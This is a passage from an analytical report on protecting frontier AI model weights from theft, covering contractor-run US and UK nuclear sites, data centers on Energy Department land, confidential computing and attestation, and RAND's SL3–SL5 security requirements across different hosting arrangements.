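Dismissing the whole company is harder. An agency must review each contract at least once every five years, but the regulation describes the government as "often limited" in its ability to replace a contractor, because the work depends on rare expertise and continuity. It therefore directs officials to take extraordinary care before signing and to secure broad rights to be involved in technical and managerial decisions. It also calls for an orderly transition of personnel when the contractor changes. In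 practice most staff stay on under the new contractor, so the change removes the old contractor's managers but probably not a spy among its technicians.

### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons, and in 2012 it planned to spend about $150 million on security. Early on July 28 of that year, an 82-year-old nun, Megan Rice, and two other anti-nuclear protesters, Greg Boertje-Obed and Michael Walli (Oak Ridge Today, 2012), cut through three fences and defaced the building that held the plant's highly enriched uranium.

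The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) describes the guards' response. Nobody promptly sent an officer to look when the alarms went off. An officer inside the building checked with a movable camera, which the rules didn't allow for this purpose, and missed the protesters even though the camera showed them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard hammering on the wall assumed it was maintenance workers, who they said often turned up at night without warning. The first officer to arrive took a phone call in the patrol vehicle and noticed the protesters only when they walked up and surrendered.

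A fixed camera covering that part of the fence had been broken for about six months. The site's main contractor, B&W Y-12, ran the cameras and alarms, while the guards worked for WSI-Oak Ridge, which had its own contract with the government. During an $85 million upgrade of the security systems, the guard company raised a large number of concerns and recommended delaying some of the new features. B&W Y-12's project manager decided that many of the concerns could wait.

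Federal officials and the contractor both received a daily list of the broken equipment, but neither worked out what the failures meant taken together. The officials told the inspector general that they could no longer intervene under a new oversight system, which relied on contractors to monitor themselves. They believed they couldn't press for a repair as long as the contractor had identified the fault and put a substitute in place, such as sending an officer to look when an alarm went off. Their quarterly reports on the site drew on the contractors' self-assessments. Before the break-in, senior officials considered Y-12 one of the better-performing sites.

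Splitting the work between a main contractor and a separate guard contractor clearly contributed to the break-in, and the government afterward put the guards under the main contractor. The division between government owner and contractor operator also did harm, because federal officials believed they had to take a hands-off approach. That approach was a policy, not a necessary part of the model. Under the regulation, the government should have broad rights to intervene. At Pantex, a contractor-run weapons plant in Texas, cameras counted as critical equipment and federal officials had to approve substitute measures.

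The government, as owner, also made some of the mistakes directly. Before the uranium building was finished in 2008, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, dropped plans for an extra barrier around it, for budget reasons according to some officials. In December 2011 the NNSA told Y-12 to plan for less security money, and the guard company responded by ending nightly interior patrols. These decisions don't explain why an officer on the scene failed to notice three intruders.

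The government temporarily halted nuclear operations at Y-12 and gave B&W Y-12 30 days to explain why it should keep its contract. A new contractor took over in 2014, although the government had started the competition for the contract before the break-in.

Security lapses at Y-12 continued after the break-in. Weeks later, in August 2012, an inspector found a copy of a security test in a guard company official's patrol vehicle, the day before a sample of officers was due to take it, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General. Security Magazine reported that the NNSA's "eyes on, hands off" oversight had contributed to the leak. In 2015, another audit found that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on upgrades without a comprehensive way of managing its security and access systems together, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, a commentary by the government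 watchdog group POGO.

The guards' mistake about the hammering would be easy to repeat at an AI data center, where hardware fails daily and technicians arrive at all hours. An AWS factory in a customer's building divides responsibility much as Y-12 did, so the site's guards and AWS's technicians could each assume the other company is handling a problem.

Earlier inspections at Y-12 had found lapses like those someone might exploit to steal a model. In 2005 investigators found that 16 foreign construction workers had used false documents to enter the site more than once. In 2009 they found an unmarked hard drive that should have been in the inventory of secret media, and 332 discs and tapes that Y-12 may not have controlled properly.

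### Los Alamos and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, repeatedly had trouble keeping track of copies of classified data. The University of California had run the lab since 1943 without competing for the contract. In 1999 investigators learned that Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there, had copied nuclear weapons codes onto portable tapes. In 2000 two hard drives containing weapons data disappeared and then turned up behind a photocopier. In 2004 the director stopped nearly all work because staff couldn't find two classified disks. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed and that the inventory was wrong.

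By then the Energy Department had already decided to put the contract up for competition, after a scandal in 2002 and 2003 over missing property and misuse of the laboratory's purchasing cards. A new company, owned by the university, the engineering firm Bechtel and others, took over in June 2006, and most of the staff stayed. That October, police found classified documents in the home of a former subcontractor employee who had scanned the laboratory's archives.

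It is hard to blame these lapses on the split between government ownership and contractor operation, since government employees could also have lost count of disks or taken papers home. The model's main fault was probably that it delayed the remedy, because the government went about 60 years without asking anyone else to bid. The eventual change of contractor didn't prevent the next leak. An AI lab has a similar problem keeping count, since its storage system makes new checkpoints throughout training and its engineers may make extra copies for convenience.

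Britain went further and ended contractor operation at the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which designs, builds and maintains its nuclear warheads. Private companies had managed AWE since 1993, and by 2020 the operator was a consortium of Lockheed Martin, Serco and Jacobs. In November 2020 the Ministry of Defence announced it would end the contract early, and on July 1, 2021, it took direct ownership of the company that runs the sites. The ministry said this would simplify its relationship with AWE and make it easier to invest in staff, technology and buildings.

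The split between government ownership and contractor operation is a more plausible cause here, but the failure was one of cost and delay. A new plant for assembling warheads was years late and about £1 billion over budget, and the government had to pay for the overrun while the consortium earned its fees. The ministry did not give theft as its reason for the change. The same staff kept working at the sites for the same company under a new shareholder, so the British decision is weak evidence about whether public ownership keeps secrets better.

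### Data centers on leased federal land

The Energy Department has also been offering land at its nuclear sites to private AI developers. It identified 16 possible sites in April 2025 and then chose four to pursue first: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). It later added Portsmouth, in Ohio.

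The government has a much smaller role in these projects than in the weapons plants, although they use the same land. Savannah River has both arrangements. In February 2026, NNSA invited bids for the contract to manage and operate the site, where the government handles nuclear materials (NNSA, 2026). In July, it chose the engineering company Amentum to negotiate a lease for a data center there (NNSA, 2026). The operating contractor will run the government's facilities. NNSA's request for proposals requires the data center's tenant to finance, build, own, operate and eventually decommission its own facility.

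| | Weapons plant under an operating contract | Data center on leased federal land |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Government | Government |
| Buildings | Government | Developer |
| Computers | Government | Developer, lab or a financing company |
| Secrets | Government | Lab |
| Staff | The contractor hires them and the government clears those who need it | The developer and its tenant hire them |
| Who can replace the operator | Government | Depends on the lease between the developer and its tenant |

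The Energy Department is therefore a landlord, but a less involved one than Applied Digital is to CoreWeave, because it doesn't supply the building or the cooling. The law firm Perkins Coie told bidders to consider the "as is, where is" nature of the leases, which generally means the tenant accepts the land in its existing condition.

Progress has been uneven:

| Site | Developer | Planned size | Latest public position |
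|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy | 10 gigawatts | OpenAI will lease about 8 gigawatts, with the first 800 megawatts due in 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.8 gigawatts | The department chose the developer in July 2026 and expects completion in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | Selected in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | Not set | The department turned down the proposals in 2026, at least for now |
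| Idaho National Laboratory | Not announced | About 44,000 acres identified | Initial proposals were due in November 2025 |

The Idaho figure comes from the American Nuclear Society's *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers*. In August 2026, Ben Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that a spokesman at Oak Ridge had told him the department would concentrate on completing and signing the Portsmouth and Paducah leases. Even the most advanced projects still lacked a final lease at that point.

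Of these sites, Portsmouth matters most for a frontier lab, but OpenAI's machines there might not be on federal land. The Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that it was leasing land at the former uranium enrichment plant to an affiliate of SB Energy, which would also pay to speed up the cleanup. But SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center*, a notice to a federal permitting agency, puts the complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the federal site. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, found that permit applications listed a little over 1,000 acres of private land for data centers and power plants, and that it was unclear where OpenAI's first buildings would go.

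In November, Pike County (2026) published a draft agreement that describes up to 17 buildings "at and around" the site, with OpenAI as the tenant. The county was still asking for public comments before settling the terms with SB Energy.

SB Energy will own and run the data centers it builds on either kind of land, and OpenAI will rent them for 20 years, according to Forster. This arrangement is close to a build-to-suit campus. SB Energy probably controls much of the physical access, but it is unclear from the announcement who will hold the administrator accounts. At Paducah, Brookfield will develop and operate the campus, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), which doesn't name a lab as the tenant.

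The department's announcements about Portsmouth and Paducah deal mainly with electricity, jobs and cleanup, and don't mention guards, clearances or any government inspection of the data halls. In its Oak Ridge solicitation, the department required bidders to be majority US-owned and to disclose foreign connections, and it barred "Entities of Concern", according to Sweetspot, a service that summarizes government tenders. The ownership rule evidently didn't apply to every federal site, since SB Energy is a subsidiary of SoftBank, a Japanese company. Restricting ownership would also do little to stop someone from bribing a technician.

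Federal land may bring some protection. The Savannah River Site covers 310 square miles and already has security for nuclear materials. A data center inside a guarded area would be harder for a stranger to approach. But the tenant couldn't rely on the guards to protect its servers unless the lease required it, and the tenant's own staff and contractors would be allowed through the gate.

A government landlord also has powers that a private one lacks. The Interior Department has paid offshore wind developers billions of dollars to give up their federal leases, using a legal mechanism that state attorneys general and members of Congress say it had no authority to use. Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, argues that if the courts allow this, the government could use the same mechanism on a data center. Losing the site would be more likely to interrupt a lab's computing than to expose its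 model weights, provided the lab had time to erase the disks.

### What would carry over to model weights

Clearances would address one of the largest gaps in the commercial arrangements, a lab's frequent inability to vet the people who repair its machines. Government investigators can look into a person's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record more thoroughly than a private employer can, and the government keeps checking after it grants a clearance. But a company can't obtain clearances just to protect its commercial secrets. The government has to need the person to have access to classified information, as it does for the staff of AWS's classified cloud regions.

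Requiring clearances for a lab's whole workforce would also exclude many researchers, because AI labs employ many people who aren't US citizens and most of them wouldn't qualify. A narrower rule for technicians and administrators would exclude fewer people, but it wouldn't cover researchers who can load the weights. Vetting reduces the risk from insiders but doesn't remove it, since Wen Ho Lee had a clearance when he copied the codes.

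State counterintelligence is another advantage. The Energy Department has counterintelligence staff at its laboratories who can draw on classified reports about what foreign spies are looking for. A landlord or neocloud would normally see only an attempted break-in or a strange job application, and might not connect them. Intelligence agencies can also warn private labs, but they can more easily share details with cleared people who work at a site every day.

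Inspection would carry over most easily. Government inspectors can test alarms, interview guards and stage mock attacks, whereas the SOC 2 audits common among neoclouds don't involve trying to break in. A lab could invite such inspections without selling its campus to the state, or the state could require them as a condition of a lease. Y-12 shows the risk of inspecting too narrowly. Its alarm system did well in an outside assessment two months before the break-in, but that assessment didn't cover the guards, cameras and repairs as a whole.

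At a weapons plant, the government owns the secret information, and the contractor needs it only to do the government's work. Under the regulation, that work is expected to be "wholly or at least substantially separate" from the contractor's other business. A lab owns its weights and earns money from them, so running its own model at a government site would be its main business. A data center serving millions of paying users also wouldn't be principally devoted to an agency's program, so the standard operating contract would not fit unless the government were the main customer.

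If the government hired another company to run the site, the lab would have to trust both of them with its weights. The government could replace the operator, but the lab could not unless it negotiated that right. An official with the right to inspect the machines might gain access that would otherwise require a court order. The lab might accept these terms in exchange for protection against foreign spies, but the US government may want to use the model in ways the lab opposes.

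Government ownership would leave some controls where they are now. Nvidia or another chipmaker would still sign the accelerators' firmware, and the contractor's administrators would still hold passwords to machines that have to read the weights. The weapons program can keep its most sensitive computers off public networks, but a lab serving a commercial model would need an outside connection to answer users' requests, and a thief could try to use that connection too.

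The Energy Department could add some of these protections to its data center leases without adopting the whole model. It could, for example, require background checks for everyone who enters a data hall, federal inspections with the lab's consent, and prompt reports to the government of suspected spying. The developers would probably resist anything that slowed construction, and the department has a reason not to press them because it has promoted the program as a way to build AI infrastructure quickly. SB Energy could also avoid such terms, at least in part, by putting OpenAI's buildings on the private land next door.

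## What encryption and attestation take out of the operator's hands

In most of these arrangements, another company's staff administer machines that hold readable weights, and the lab relies on contracts, audits and the operator's own software to keep those staff from looking at the weights. Confidential computing would let the lab rely on hardware for part of that protection.

Accelerators need unencrypted weights, because methods for computing on encrypted data are still too slow for a large model. With confidential computing, the server decrypts the weights only inside a protected environment called an enclave. The hardware stops the operating system, the hypervisor and anyone logged in to them from reading the enclave's memory, and it disables debugging tools there. The lab releases the decryption key only after receiving proof of what the machine is running.

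Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out how a lab could do this on servers it doesn't control. Pattern Labs is a security company that has since renamed itself Irregular. The design covers only inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, and it works like this:

1. The lab encrypts the weights, puts them in the operator's storage and leaves the key on a key server.
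2. The operator's software starts a protected environment on a machine and copies the encrypted weights into it.
3. The hardware computes fingerprints of the software that has started, including the boot code. It signs a report containing these fingerprints and a public key that the environment has just created.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of versions that the lab accepts.
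5. If they match, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the environment's public key and sends it back.
6. The environment opens the key, decrypts the weights and starts answering users.

These messages pass through the operator's machines, but an administrator who copied the reply in step 5 couldn't decrypt it, because only the environment has the matching private key. The lab therefore needs to trust the operator's administrators much less, but it has to trust other people at each step.

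### The chip's signature

The key server accepts a report because a chip signed it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Someone who stole the manufacturer's signing keys, or extracted the key from one genuine chip, could sign a false report about a machine with no protection. The key server couldn't detect the forgery because the signature would be valid, as Pogorelec points out in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026).

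The lab also has to trust the manufacturer's design, most of which it can't examine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes an attempt by outside researchers to work out how Nvidia's version operates from scattered documents and experiments. Only one component, an operating system driver, was open source, and the researchers offered reasoned guesses about the parts they couldn't test. They reported their security findings to Nvidia.

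Some services bring in another company to check the reports. In September 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere introduced encrypted inference that should keep both Cohere and the cloud provider from seeing customers' data, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026). Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that Intel Trust Authority, an outside service, checks the reports. The cloud provider then has no part in the check, but if the servers have Intel processors, Intel is vouching for its own chips.

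A report also describes only one moment. AWS takes a server's fingerprints at startup, according to its *Attestable AMIs*, so a change made while the server is running shows up only after a restart, and only if it survives.

### The key server and its list

Whoever maintains the list of accepted versions has as much power as whoever holds the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit the key server's rules can in effect decrypt the weights, even if the rules are correct today. An intruder with a stolen administrator account could edit the rules to give themselves access and then request the key.

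The lab can choose where the key server runs, and the choice largely determines who has that power:

| Where the key server runs | Advantage | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's key service, in the lab's account | Easy to set up, because some services already check the reports | The operator could bypass the rules, and a thief with the lab's administrator account could change them |
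| A machine that the lab controls elsewhere | The operator can't edit the rules | The lab has to secure an outside connection and write the checking software without mistakes |
| Inside the protected environment | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, because some environments have no permanent storage |

Since September 2025, AWS customers have been able to build a system image with a known fingerprint and restrict a key to servers that match it, according to AWS (2025). This is a good way for a lab to keep out its own administrators. It protects less well against AWS, which runs the key service, operates the server and makes the hardware that the attestation report relies on.

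RAND's two highest security levels require a key that the protected environment generates and keeps, which in effect means the third option. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret those levels as also requiring code audited and signed in advance, and protection against physical attack.

The lab also has to remove old versions from the list of approved programs. If it fixes a flaw in a program but leaves the old version's fingerprint on the list, an intruder could start the old version, exploit the flaw and receive the key. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. They also recommend logging every decryption. A thief who gets only encrypted weights can still store them and wait for someone to leak the key or break the encryption.

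In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE published an open standard for this exchange, the Weight Custody Manifest. It is for labs whose models run on a customer's infrastructure, as Anthropic's can in an AWS AI Factory. The key server sends a one-time challenge so that nobody can reuse an old report, and it can require evidence from both the main processor and the GPU. The lab can withdraw access later, though a machine that already has the key would presumably keep working until it had to request the key again.

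OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration uses artificial chip reports, so its 91 tests check the software's logic and don't show that any machine is secure. A lab would have to test the hardware it planned to use.

### The program that reads the weights

An attestation report can show that an approved program is running, but the program might leak the weights. It has to decrypt them, so the lab needs to know that it does nothing else with them.

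If the operator compiles the program, the lab can't be sure the operator hasn't added something. If the lab compiles it, the operator's customers have the same worry about their prompts. A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes one solution, a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code and checks that the results are identical. Both parties still depend on the compiler and on outside code libraries, so the paper recommends using as few of these as possible.

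*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes recent incidents at two small companies that use protected environments to keep customers' prompts private. At one, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, an intruder exploited a flaw in software inside the protected environment. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that such companies run. Neither case involved a frontier lab's weights, and a large lab could afford much more review. OpenAI is now also testing private inference.

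Operations that are harmless on their own may also leak data in combination. The server's main processor usually decides which jobs an accelerator runs and in what order, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls it could string approved operations together to carry data out. Current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. The draft considers two remedies promising:

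- The accelerator's firmware could accept only an approved sequence of tasks. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does this.
- The lab could combine its operations into larger blocks and verify that no combination of them leaks. This doesn't need the chipmaker's help, but it may be complicated for the lab.

### What Nvidia, Google and Amazon offer

The protected environment has to include the accelerators, and chips differ in how much of the protection they provide themselves. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs rely on the server's main processor for memory isolation and code checks, so a flaw in that processor could expose weights on the GPU. For defense against the most capable states, their draft calls for an accelerator that can by itself block access from the rest of the server, whatever privileges the server's software has. It also calls for tamper protection,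 because the vendors' threat models exclude physical attacks.

Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, was ramping into full production in 2026. VentureBeat's article *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security* (2026) reports that one rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, encrypts every connection between its chips. This is useful for frontier models, which must be split across many GPUs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the links between accelerators out of their design. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the protection reduces speed only slightly.

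Nvidia also makes the main processors in these racks, so the lab has one fewer company to trust. But even with encrypted connections, a GPU still needs the main processor's help to shut out the rest of the server. The cryptographic check covers the software on the machine but not the people in the data hall, so VentureBeat goes too far in arguing that customers can verify their security cryptographically and no longer need to rely on contractual trust in cloud providers.

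Google announced a TPU system for confidential computing on November 9 in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). *Google launches two new TPUs for long-context AI and hardware-level data security* (Williams, 2026) reports the company's claim that TPU 8tx protects the weights while they are in memory, with almost no loss of speed. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still lists the system as "coming soon" and describes it as suited to inference and small-scale training.

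TPU 8tx uses AMD main processors instead of Google's Axion, probably because Google's audited confidential computing software works only on Intel-compatible processors, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. Protection therefore seems to depend partly on the main processor again. The lab has to trust AMD as well as Google, but a report signed by an AMD chip would give it some evidence that doesn't come from Google.

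Google already uses attestation on older TPUs for Private AI Compute, a service that processes data from Google's own users. Google says that from the sixth-generation TPU, Trillium, onward, the service's trusted machines run only attested software and administrators can't access them. An outside assessment found that Google had robustly limited the risk to users' data unless Google "as a whole organization" decides otherwise, The Hacker News (2025) reported.

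That exception matters for Anthropic, which competes with Google and uses its chips. At a Fluidstack site such as Somerset, TPUs that signed attestation reports could protect Anthropic's weights from Fluidstack's administrators, but much less well from Google, which designs the chips.

Amazon's Trainium servers rely on Nitro, which the company says keeps its staff out. Nitro also encrypts traffic between Trainium2 servers, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that servers with the newer Trainium3 chip became generally available in December 2025. The attestation that AWS introduced in September 2025 also works on servers with GPUs and AI accelerators, according to *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a company talk.

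AWS doesn't appear to offer a report signed by the Trainium chip. Anthropic could check which system image it had started at Rainier, but it would depend on Amazon for assurance about the chip.

Attestation is most useful to a company when the chips come from someone other than the operator. In June 2026, for example, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute, the system that handles AI requests from its devices, onto Google Cloud, with Intel and Nvidia also taking part, according to Google Cloud (2026). Google runs the machines, while Intel and Nvidia probably sign at least some of the attestation reports. Apple is protecting its users' data, but a lab could divide trust over its model weights in the same way.

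### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a different approach, which restricts what can enter and leave the building. It describes purpose-built SL5 sites that run finished models and protect them from the most capable states.

RAND's design divides the system into separate parts connected by data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. An administrator can't hold a normal remote session over such a link, because commands and responses have to travel in opposite directions. Because some data still has to leave for users to get answers, the design also relies on mathematically verified rules for communication between the parts. RAND recommends giving the site as few features as possible, since each one gives an attacker something else to exploit.

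Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, reached similar conclusions in slides on protecting an AI data center from a state. Comer works at RAND. The two listed the steps a data center has to carry out, removed the unnecessary ones, and settled on these choices:

- intermittent service that can tolerate delays
- fixed software and no networking
- custom, special-purpose equipment
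- restrictions on what people can bring in
- very few people on site

They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside". If they are right, a lab can't turn a rented cluster into an SL5 site by switching on confidential computing.

RAND says the design could be built today with proven technology, but its restrictions on connections, software and physical access would be hard to reconcile with a commercial service that has millions of users and changes its software often. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The lab would still have to trust whoever built the site and the few people who work there, but it would have to trust far fewer remote administrators.

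### What an operator can still do

Suppose a lab runs its model in protected environments on a neocloud's machines, keeps the key server on its own premises and makes no mistakes. An insider at the neocloud would then get these results:

| What the insider tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Copies the stored weights or a backup | Gets encrypted files |
| Logs in as an administrator and reads the server's memory | The hardware keeps the weights hidden |
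| Reinstalls the server with altered software | The key server refuses to release the key |
| Installs old firmware with a known flaw | The key server refuses, if the report shows the version and the lab has taken it off the list |
| Starts extra copies of the approved program | May be able to use the model without permission, but can't copy the weights |
| Opens a running server and attacks the chips | May succeed, because commercial protections don't cover this |
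| Switches the machines off | Succeeds |

Among the operator's controls, confidential computing limits the management plane most. One administrator account could otherwise reach the weights across a whole cluster by copying storage or reading memory. The account can still shut down, duplicate or reconfigure machines, but it can't read what they are computing. The lab still has to limit how many machines may receive the decryption key, because an attestation report identifies the program requesting it but not who started that program.

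The operator loses less control over firmware. It still installs the firmware but can't hide an old or altered version as easily. The manufacturer can still sign new versions, and the lab becomes more dependent on the manufacturer.

Encryption and attestation protect least against people with physical access to the machine, and researchers with that access have defeated this kind of protection. Someone at the rack can reach fewer machines than an administrator can, but a thief needs only one copy of the weights. A lab that relies on confidential computing therefore still has to consider the risk from the landlord's electricians, the repair technicians and the customer who hosts an AWS AI Factory.

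*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that current protected environments were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. It proposes a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing that uses them. Other equipment could send it requests only through a minimal interface, with no general-purpose software in between. The agenda ranks the module eighth in importance among its priorities, and the device is still a proposal.

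These designs don't stop an operator from switching machines off, blocking the connection to the key server or deleting the encrypted files. SpaceX could still end Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 on 90 days' notice, and Google could take over a Fluidstack lease. The lab would lose the computing capacity in either event, but encryption would reduce the risk to the weights, since a new operator would inherit disks it couldn't read and the lab could destroy the key instead of erasing every disk.

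Training is a larger gap. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design starts with a finished model, so if a lab trains on rented machines without similar protection, the operator could copy the weights before the lab encrypts them for release. The paper mentions two remedies. The lab can harden the training servers and destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as it has encrypted a copy, or it can train inside a protected environment too. The first still leaves readable weights on the operator's machines throughout training, which can take months.

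## Which security requirements each arrangement can meet

Encryption doesn't yet protect weights from someone who can open a running server, so a lab that wants to keep out a capable state also needs control over buildings, cables and people. The SL5 draft that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 describes what that would take, focusing on measures that need years of preparation. Security chiefs at OpenAI and Fluidstack and the deputy security chief at Anthropic contributed, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

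### What the SL5 draft requires of a site

Six of the requirements depend heavily on who runs the site:

- The network that trains and runs the protected models is air-gapped. It can join several sites, but only through encrypted links with two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers.
- Systems that can read the weights sit in a "weight enclave", a closed part of that network. Each enclave is in a single facility. A lab can have several enclaves but can't connect them directly over a network.
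- Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave.
- The rooms follow ICD 705, the US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier without windows, shielding contains radio signals, and everyone enters through a mantrap.
- Only staff who pass the strictest of five levels of vetting may enter unescorted. One of them has to accompany anyone else, including suppliers' technicians.
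- Two authorized people must be present at all times, and critical operations on the weights need two people's approval.

The single-facility rule lets a lab keep copies in several places, but the lab would have to move a large model between enclaves on encrypted disks. Training across distant sites might become impossible, because the machines would normally exchange far more data than the limit allows.

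Even within the New Carlisle campus, which has many buildings, enclave traffic between separately shielded buildings would have to run through hardened, alarmed conduit, whether or not the lab had encrypted it. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

### What the bandwidth limit stops

The draft sets no figure for the limit and tells each lab to choose one to suit its models and likely attackers. RAND's 2024 report suggests limits tighter than one megabit per second, the speed at which a terabyte takes about 93 days to copy:

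| Limit | Average speed | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 1,000,000 bits per second | 93 days |
| RAND's SL5 limit, 50 gigabytes a month | About 154,000 bits per second | 20 months |
| RAND's SL4 example, 5% of the weights' size a year | About 12,700 bits per second | 20 years |

For a model of this size, the SL5 figure is looser than the SL4 one. But the SL5 figure also counts disks and paper that people carry out, and RAND's SL5 includes all the SL4 measures.

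A thief may not need all of a one-terabyte model. RAND points out that a model can work well with its weights rounded to four bits each, and that part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. It therefore advises labs to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the full size. For a one-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes, which would take only nine days to transfer at one megabit per second, so that speed is too high to allow.

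A tight limit on outgoing data also restricts the service a lab can sell. If a token takes about four bytes, one megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens per second, enough for about 1,000 people receiving answers at 30 tokens per second each. The limit in RAND's SL4 example would support about 13. Compression would raise these numbers, but not to the millions of users that a frontier lab serves. The lab could open more sites, each with its own limit, but each site would hold another copy of the weights.

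In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart called it an open question whether labs could keep running models for users at SL5 at all. SL5's restrictions are better suited to training and internal research.

The limit also doesn't stop someone from removing a drive. A technician who takes ten minutes to carry a one-terabyte drive to a car moves data at an average of more than 13 gigabits per second, about 13,000 times as fast as a one-megabit-per-second connection. The limit works only if the lab can also stop people from removing drives or replacing the device that enforces it. If another company runs the hall, its staff could do both.

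### RAND's measures for SL3 and SL4

SL5 is a distant goal for labs that were probably between SL2 and SL3 in 2025. At SL3, RAND's measures already affect the choice of site:

- The lab keeps weights in a small number of centrally managed places. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy.
- In a cloud, the weights are on a network reserved for sensitive data. RAND's example is AWS GovCloud as opposed to standard AWS. The lab doesn't share the machines with other organizations.
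- Anyone coming from a public area has to pass two locked doors or staffed checkpoints to reach the machines. The guards work for the lab or a high-end security company, not the building's owner.
- No outside service has access to the weights, and suppliers that could reach sensitive material need security as good as the lab's.

SL4 adds a requirement to keep the weights in a physically separate setup. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service can't provide this, though a more "boutique" one might. The lab's hardware needs at least its own room, which one or two people can't enter without further approval. Third parties must never have access to the weights or the setup. SL4 also requires confidential computing that withstands physical attack, which current accelerators don't offer.

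The SL4 ban on third parties could rule out every site that another company operates. RAND lets a lab draw the boundary of the setup around a whole data center or around a single device. If the boundary is the data center, the operator's technicians are third parties working inside it. If it is a sealed device, they can repair the cooling and replace cables without crossing it, but the device has to resist anyone who tries to open it. Until devices that can do this exist, a lab that rents can meet many of the SL4 measures but probably not the ban on third parties.

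### Who holds each control

The accelerator's manufacturer signs its firmware under every arrangement, so the firmware column below shows who installs it. The entries describe the usual case.

| Arrangement | Physical access | Firmware | Management plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cloud | Provider | Provider | Provider, with the lab controlling only its own accounts |
| Hyperscaler campus for one lab | Hyperscaler | Hyperscaler | Hyperscaler, with the lab controlling only its own accounts |
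| Hyperscaler's equipment in a customer's building | Customer or its landlord for the building, hyperscaler for the machines | Hyperscaler | Hyperscaler |
| Neocloud cluster | Landlord and neocloud | Neocloud | Neocloud, with the lab controlling the operating system on bare metal |
| Wholesale colocation leased by the lab | Landlord for the building, lab for the machines | Lab | Lab |
| Powered shell or build-to-suit site | Lab or landlord, depending on the lease | Lab | Lab |
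| Campus the lab runs for itself | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| Rival lab's campus | Rival | Probably the rival | Probably the rival, perhaps with some access for the lab |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated site | Contractor, under government rules | Contractor | Contractor, with government approval of classified systems |

A contract can give a lab exclusive use of machines and control of the device that caps outgoing data, and it can limit the operator's logins. Walls, shielding and protected cable routes require construction. Rules for staff are harder to obtain, because another company's employees have to follow them.

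The draft requires intrusive vetting. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances. People in the upper levels have to report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs. Those at the highest level also face intensive monitoring and limits on where they can work afterward, and the lab screens them again every 13 months. An electrician who works for the landlord has little reason to accept such vetting for one tenant.

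Escorts are the alternative, but they have to come from the lab or from a company willing to vet its staff to the same standard. Keeping two vetted people in one hall around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or nine people on 40-hour weeks, not counting holiday cover. The lab would need more whenever contractors came in.

### How far each arrangement can go

In the public cloud, a lab can pay for servers it shares with nobody, and possibly for a region reserved for sensitive data. It can't alter the building, and AWS's standard terms don't let it enter. The lab may be able to meet SL3 if the provider vets its staff well and keeps them away from the weights. The provider also guards its own buildings, which RAND's rule on guards seems to forbid. RAND probably wrote the rule with ordinary landlords in mind, since a hyperscaler's security team is closer to the professional service that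 RAND wants.

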